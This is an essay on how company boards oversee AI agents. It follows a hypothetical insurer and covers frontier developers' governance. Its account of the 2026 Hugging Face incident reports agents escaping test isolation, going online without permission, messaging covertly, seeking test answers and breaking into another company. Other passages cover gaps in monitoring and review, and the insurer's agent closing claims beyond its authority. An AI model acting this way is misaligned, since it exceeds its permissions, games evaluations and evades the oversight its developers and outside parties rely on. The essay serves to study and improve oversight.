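In 2019 the same group found that companies with "digitally savvy" boards outperformed their peers by about 30% on several measures. By 2024, 72% of large companies' boards met that definition, and MIT Sloan's *Successful companies now have AI-savvy boards* calls digital savvy "merely table stakes". The researchers then changed their definition to use newer keywords and found a new advantage. These skills may be valuable until everyone has them, but successful companies may also be the first to adopt each new vocabulary.

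Others tend to drop these cautions when they repeat the result. Korn Ferry, which recruits directors and executives, says in *AI Is Here. Is Your Board Ready?* that the companies outperformed their peers by "10.9%", although the study measured percentage points against an industry average.

Specialists are also hard to find. The Conference Board found that 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies have disclosed expertise in AI (Business Chief, 2026). If each board has about 11 members, that is roughly one expert for every three or four boards. Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* says that few candidates combine such expertise with substantial board experience. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* found that, among 1,120 large and mid-sized companies, the share of boards reporting an AI expert rose from 15% to 25% between the end of 2021 and June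 2025. It concluded that many had failed to make the most of that expertise.

When a board appoints an AI specialist, the other directors may stop asking questions. Sandlin and colleagues warn boards against relying on a single director's expertise and recommend verifying directors' claims to AI experience. One director interviewed for Deloitte's *Navigating uncertainty* would not add a "one-trick pony" who brings only AI expertise. The publication reports the opinions of nine interviewed directors and does not test them.

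The insurer probably needs two or three directors who can tell an enforced limit from a written instruction, and a whole board willing to ask what total a percentage is based on. It can develop these skills mostly through training. The AICD, which sells courses, lists training first among its options, ahead of recruiting directors or setting up an advisory committee of experts. It says Westpac, an Australian bank, teaches its directors and executives together, covering culture and responsible AI before the technology. At Westpac's monthly executive forum, staff demonstrate AI systems live instead of showing slides. The AICD gives no evidence that any of this improved the board's decisions.

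Practice on realistic cases seems more promising. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company whose directors worked through a simulated lawsuit over discrimination by an AI system. The exercise exposed gaps in the company's processes. The insurer's directors could spend an hour settling 20 old claims using the policy wording, then compare their decisions with the agent's. They would learn where the wording is ambiguous, which is where the agent is most likely to go wrong.

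### When the questions become routine

If directors ask the same eight questions every quarter, managers will prepare for them. That can be useful, since a head of claims who expects to be asked when she last stopped the agent will make sure she has a recent date. The danger is that her reply later becomes a polished paragraph that nobody tests. Long lists make this worse. Two of Touhill's 25 questions appear twice, word for word, and a committee working through a list that long might easily miss the repetition.

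Some questions invite ritual answers. In *Agentic AI*, Sanatkumar (2026), a New Zealand company director, wishes more boards would ask whether they are using AI for the sake of the technology or of their customers. The question may start a good discussion about strategy, but no manager will say it is for the technology, so the reply cannot reveal a problem.

Shorter lists of questions probably get more honest answers. The AICD reports that when the software company Atlassian shortened the form its staff complete before using a new AI system, they were more likely to fill it in accurately. This is the company's own experience with staff, not a study of boards. The insurer's risk committee could ask two or three of the eight questions at each meeting without announcing which, and choose one document itself to read in full. Sandlin and colleagues call it "circular governance" when the people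 being overseen set the terms of the oversight. Managers come close to doing this when they know in advance both the question and the evidence.

AI could make directors' questioning a pure formality. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, has built an agent that helps its directors analyse board papers, according to the AICD. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, Jeffrey Tobias, an adjunct professor, suggests that directors use agents as partners in governance and research. An agent may well spot an inconsistency in a long board paper that a tired director would miss. But if a director's agent drafts the questions and a manager's agent drafts the replies, a meeting could go smoothly without anyone having thought about the claims. The judge in the Star case saw nothing wrong in principle with directors using AI to digest their papers,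 but he warned against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on it without an agreed policy.

### Asking without managing

Managers sometimes complain, with some reason, that close questioning turns directors into a second layer of management. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards may want updates on AI projects every month or even every two weeks, and a committee that meets its head of claims that often may begin to run her department. A director interviewed by Deloitte also worries that discussing the latest AI developments could displace something more important.

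A question's level of detail matters less than who makes the decision that follows. If a director asks "Which claims are in the sample?", the question is detailed, but the head of claims still decides how to sample. A director who says "Recheck 300 claims a day instead of 200" is making a management decision. That director will find it awkward to criticise the sample size later, and if it proves too small, the head of claims can say that the committee picked it.

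The committee may go further over the closed claims, because the board had not given the agent authority to refuse claims. It can suspend the agent's power to close claims until it sees evidence that the fault is fixed. The head of claims then decides how to find the customers, whether to change the 14-day deadline and which handlers take on the extra work. If her answers keep falling short, the committee can still act without running the claims department itself. It can set a deadline, ask internal audit to investigate, reduce the agent's limits or press the chief executive to replace her.

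Directors may also want to talk to the engineers who run the agent. They can learn a great deal that way, but the head of claims should know about the conversation and the director should not give instructions. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* suggests that boards check whether directors' own use of AI is eroding the distinction between their role and management's. A director who ran her own agent over the insurer's claims records might find a fault that everyone else had missed. She should give her findings to internal audit, because if she brings her own figures to the meeting, the committee will spend its time checking her work instead of the head of claims'.

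## Boards of companies that build frontier AI

Only the supplier can stop the model that the insurer's claims agent runs on, and the supplier's directors depend on managers to tell them when a model is behaving dangerously. In 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems more than six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents online without permission.

### Who can stop a model

OpenAI has the most explicit arrangement. Its Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the authority to delay a release over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website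 Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after a year of review by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They let the change go ahead on conditions:

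- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company must put public safety above shareholders' interests, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
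- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it gets about AI safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Both attorneys general check on OpenAI every quarter. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if necessary. OpenAI's committee therefore has an outside official with a legal interest in whether it works, unlike a risk committee at an ordinary company. But Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

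The two boards still overlap. Bret Taylor chairs both, and the condition requires only two directors to sit on the Foundation's board and not the company's. A director who sits on both could approve the company's launch plans and then judge their safety. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He would count as the second of the two directors, because he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He can probably tell whether a limit is enforced or only written as an instruction. He is also a former employee, so some people will question his independence.

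Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that influences who sits on the board, but no committee with explicit power over releases. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and a special class of shares lets them elect and remove a number of directors that was designed to grow to a majority. If managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace the directors they had chosen, which is slower than ordering a delay. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

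The other large American developers disclose less about their boards' role in these decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sends plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils of managers. In 2024 shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rejected a proposal to add AI to the charter of the board's audit committee. Meta's framework, published in 2025, left release decisions to senior managers. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, named staff as "risk owners" in its framework the same year.

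| Company | Who decides on a risky release | Who can replace the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, whom the Safety and Security Committee can overrule | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Managers, under the board | The trust, for the directors it elects; shareholders, for the others |
| Google | Managers' councils, under Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold a majority of votes |
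| Meta | Senior managers, under the board | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of votes |
| xAI | Managers, under SpaceX's board | Elon Musk, who holds a majority of votes |

In the last three rows, the founders can dismiss any director who opposes them, and at Meta and SpaceX the founder is also the chief executive. Independent directors at these companies can ask questions, record their objections in the minutes and resign, but they cannot stop the founder from releasing a model.

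### The November 2023 crisis

OpenAI's directors discovered the limits of their formal power in November 2023. The non-profit's board then had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no further public explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision only minutes before it became public.

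The directors had the legal right to do this, since only they could appoint or remove a chief executive and investors had no vote. Within days, however, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter too. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

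The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had little chance to exercise judgement over such an important release.

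The episode suggests that a board is weakest when its only remedy is dismissing the chief executive. A committee that delays a release by two weeks gives employees much less reason to walk out, and it can explain why it did so. In this respect, OpenAI's present arrangement is better than the one that failed. But nobody outside the company has seen the committee refuse a release that managers wanted, so it is unclear whether employees and investors would accept a long delay before a profitable launch. The directors' silence in 2023 also lost them support. A committee that expects to use its power should agree beforehand on what to tell staff and investors.

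### The Hugging Face incident

A power to delay releases covers only models that a company intends to release. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the most serious known incident involving a developer's own agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some got online, looked for the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

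The agents had strong incentives to cheat and no good way to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software of its commercial product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The most dangerous version was therefore the one used inside the company, and no release decision would bring that version before a committee.

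The weeks before the break-in are the most useful part of the story for directors. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents on an internal server | Nothing on record |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
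| 27 June | Set off a security alert during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Made the internal server crash | Security staff opened an incident, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server |
| 7 July | | Allowed hacking tests to resume |
| 8 July | Got online again and resumed messaging one another | Nothing on record |
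| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | A new alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link with Hugging Face |

OpenAI staff had the first warning 46 days before the break-in began and the second 14 days before. Hugging Face found the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days passed before an alert prompted OpenAI to act, and OpenAI took another day to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

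OpenAI acknowledges that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Leaders who handled the server crash did not know that agents were using the server to communicate, or why that mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May. So the people deciding whether to restart the tests on 7 July did not know the fact that would have worried them most. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody hid it, whereas executives at Star hid bad news from their board. At Boeing, employees' concerns also failed to reach the board, but managers there had heard them.

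The on-call staff's decision on 27 June may have been reasonable given what they knew. A test of hacking ability is meant to produce suspicious activity, and stopping one wastes expensive computing time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had already traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They treated this as part of the test. Staff need an escalation trigger for such cases, because they cannot be expected to recognise that one odd event is the start of a larger one.

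Under the insurer's triggers, the whole board must hear within 24 hours about any agent that gets past an enforced limit. A developer could not copy that rule, because its agents probe their surroundings constantly. Under a narrower rule, the committee's chair could hear within a day about any agent that reaches an outside system without permission or communicates with other agents in ways nobody authorised. Kolter would then have heard in late May and could have asked, before the tests resumed in July, whether the agents had done anything else with their access.

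Monitoring also had a gap that a director could have found with a simple question. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents used inside the company, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is the company's own and was made in hindsight, but the gap is not in dispute. The monitoring left out the runs with the fewest safeguards, just as the insurer's random sample left out the claims its agent closed. A director should ask which runs the monitors do not cover and why.

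OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed one to stop it. The company is also setting out which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It paused training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's post on the incident mentions significant costs and delays to research but does not state whether managers or directors ordered the pause.

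### When the directors heard

OpenAI's published accounts do not establish when its directors first learned that agents had escaped their test environment. In a post dated 21 July, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. The post shows that the committee was involved after the break-in, but not whether anyone had told it about the internet access in May, the alert in June or the server crash in July.

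The technical report says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response and that the committee provided independent oversight at board level. Its chronology of key events records some agent actions to the minute but has no entry for a briefing of directors. OpenAI's longer public post of 26 August does not mention directors. Most likely, the committee heard nothing before 19 July because the leaders responsible for the response did not understand the problem themselves. This is an inference, which OpenAI could confirm or correct by publishing the date the committee was first briefed.

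OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, for an independent review of only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages on what the agents did, but the review's scope excluded the warnings in May and June and the decisions people made about them. A board committee that oversees such a review should set its scope, because managers whose decisions are in question have a reason to keep it narrow.

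Later events made it harder to be confident that bad news will travel upwards:

- OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This comes from a machine-written summary of press coverage, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new owners may do the work equally well, but directors should know who now writes the reports they used to get from that team.
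- In October the company dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One was METR's technical contact. They deny wrongdoing and fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

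Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. Whatever the reason for them, other employees may now hesitate to talk to auditors. The committee could respond by meeting METR without managers present, as audit committees do with internal auditors. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a coalition of 15 states also wants answers and blames inadequate safeguards and oversight.

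### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the Trump administration on controlling their most advanced models. Its four layers of control resemble the three lines that other companies use, with the board on top. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported.

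| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for controls that watch whether models enter systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
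| Independent board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The accord gives directors at all six companies a defined job. Until now, most of these companies had not publicly given a committee responsibility for stopping a dangerous model. The auditor could give directors information that did not come from managers. Because the main American competitors signed together, none has to fear being the only one to spend time and money on these checks. Congress would have struggled to pass a law and bring it into force in four months.

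The main objection is that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so a company that misses a date loses only some reputation. The companies promise only to aim for the board committee's date. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be accommodating, as some financial auditors have been. Financial auditors at least work to accounting standards that somebody else wrote. Here the auditors may start work up to a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. The standards and the committee's first meeting are both due on 31 January, so the committee could have little to review except promises.

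The announced dates also don't commit a company to publishing what its auditor finds. The insurer's directors may have to negotiate in the contract for a report on the model their claims agent depends on. Independence means less where one shareholder controls the votes. At Meta or SpaceX, the committee could find a serious fault and report it to a board whose members the founder can remove.

The accord has no penalties, but it might still matter in court. Directors who publicly promised an independent committee and then never convened it would have trouble claiming they did not know what oversight required. That could help shareholders allege bad faith at a company incorporated in Delaware. But because an accord is not a law, it would not solve the problem that defeated the SolarWinds claim.

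### State laws and audits

State laws have penalties, but they mostly require disclosure, not audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

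New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Some enacted and proposed laws would go further by establishing independent organisations to verify developers' safety claims, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

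Reporting duties would not necessarily have brought the Hugging Face incident to the state's attention. One of California's categories of reportable incident, loss of control of a model, applies only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Lawyers could argue over whether another category fits. The reporting deadline also runs from when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise this one until July. Such a deadline does little if the staff who see the first sign do not know that it is reportable.

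These laws do change a board's legal position in one respect. A developer that fails to publish its framework or report an incident breaks the law, so its directors could no longer describe that failure as an ordinary business risk. Directors should therefore at least ask for a list of the incidents that managers considered reporting to a state but decided not to.

### Handing research to agents

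The Hugging Face agents were doing tests that people had set. Developers increasingly let agents do the research itself, which changes how much a board can learn from the people it questions. Pistillo and colleagues call this transfer of research to agents "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions, and think it will be complete when no person is still involved in any of the three.

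Delegation to AI has gone furthest in carrying out the work. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected in the paper, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. The share of its AI research that its model, Claude, "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Decisions have been delegated least, since people still set the overall direction and approve large steps such as releases.

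Review lies in between, and here Pistillo and colleagues make their most striking claim: people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. No company published that figure. The researchers worked it out from separate disclosures:

1. Anthropic says its monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand.
2. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million records a week.
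3. People review about 50 of them a week, which is between 0.00005% and 0.0001%.

OpenAI's reporting implies that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions for human review. The two companies' figures measure different things, since Anthropic's covers only its most-used internal platform. Both count only dedicated safety review and omit engineers who read an agent's code before using it, so the true share of work that a person looks at must be higher. It would have to be thousands of times higher to match the 2% of claims that the insurer rechecks.

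Human review of a tiny share of records can be enough if the monitors flag the right ones. But people see only what the monitors flag, so they would rarely see a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors can't detect. The insurer avoids this problem by drawing its sample at random. Random sampling alone would not work at Anthropic's scale, since 50 records out of 50 million would almost never include a rare fault. A developer therefore needs to know how often its monitors miss faults, which it can learn by planting errors. Apollo has tested automated checks this way at both companies. According to the paper, nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

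The paper proposes measures that governments could require. A developer's directors could ask for the same figures now.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Whether review catches faults | Share of planted faults that both the monitors and the people miss |
| How long a fault lasts | Time from an agent's action to the flag, to a person's review, to the repair |
| How much agents lead | Level of automation for each kind of research task, noting any line of research in which agents lead every step |
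| What agents can use | Computing power they may spend without asking, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions people keep | A published list |
| Whether people really decide | Share of planted bad proposals that people reject |
| Whether the limits hold | An account of every case in which an agent made a decision on the list |

The second measure resembles the insurer's harm window. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after somebody had noticed, whereas in the insurer's weekend fault most of it came before. The measure would also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take nearly two years to review, although Pistillo and colleagues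 concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

The paper's larger argument is more speculative. If a developer unknowingly let agents with the wrong goals run its research, they could pass those goals to the next model or weaken the tests that would reveal them, and each generation could be worse. No developer has reported this, and the paper presents the cycle as an illustration. Its evidence for a near deadline comes from companies' forecasts that AI could build its successors without people by 2027 or 2028, and those companies benefit when investors believe them. Apollo, which does this kind of testing, would gain from a rule that required it. The proposed measures would still be useful, because a board would want to know how often its reviewers miss a fault even if the cycle never begins.

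Outsiders may have difficulty getting these figures. In November, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues consider the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of its decisive evidence appeared only in redacted form, and a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway. The auditors that companies hire under the accord could face the same difficulty. A board committee is better placed, because managers cannot cite confidentiality to withhold information from their own directors.

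### Which decisions to keep for people

Senior people still make the consequential decisions at frontier developers, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. No company has made clear which of those decisions it will always keep for people, however capable its agents become. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not yet named them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates:

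- approving an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment;
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- building further models on a particular version;
- pausing or resuming work because of a risk;
- retiring or replacing a model.

A board could not take all of these decisions itself without running the laboratory. Most belong to named managers, but the list itself is a matter reserved for the board. Weakening oversight should require more than a manager's approval, because turning off a monitor for one test can be a first step in authority creep and also removes the evidence that would reveal the effects of doing so. The committee could approve any exemption from monitoring for the most capable models and give each exemption an expiry date.

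Reserving a decision for people also does not guarantee that people make it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly told participants' AI agents to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Agents could influence a director in the same way if they research and draft the paper the director relies on to approve a training run. For the largest decisions, the committee could ask someone who has not seen the agents' recommendation to write an independent case against the proposal.

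The list should also include restarting after a failure. OpenAI's staff opened a security incident on 5 July and let the hacking tests resume two days later. The company has since acknowledged that it needs clearer rules on who can approve a restart. If the restart had required a written account of everything the agents had done since May and approval from someone outside the team that ran the tests, the internal team that saw the agents online would have had a reason to come forward.
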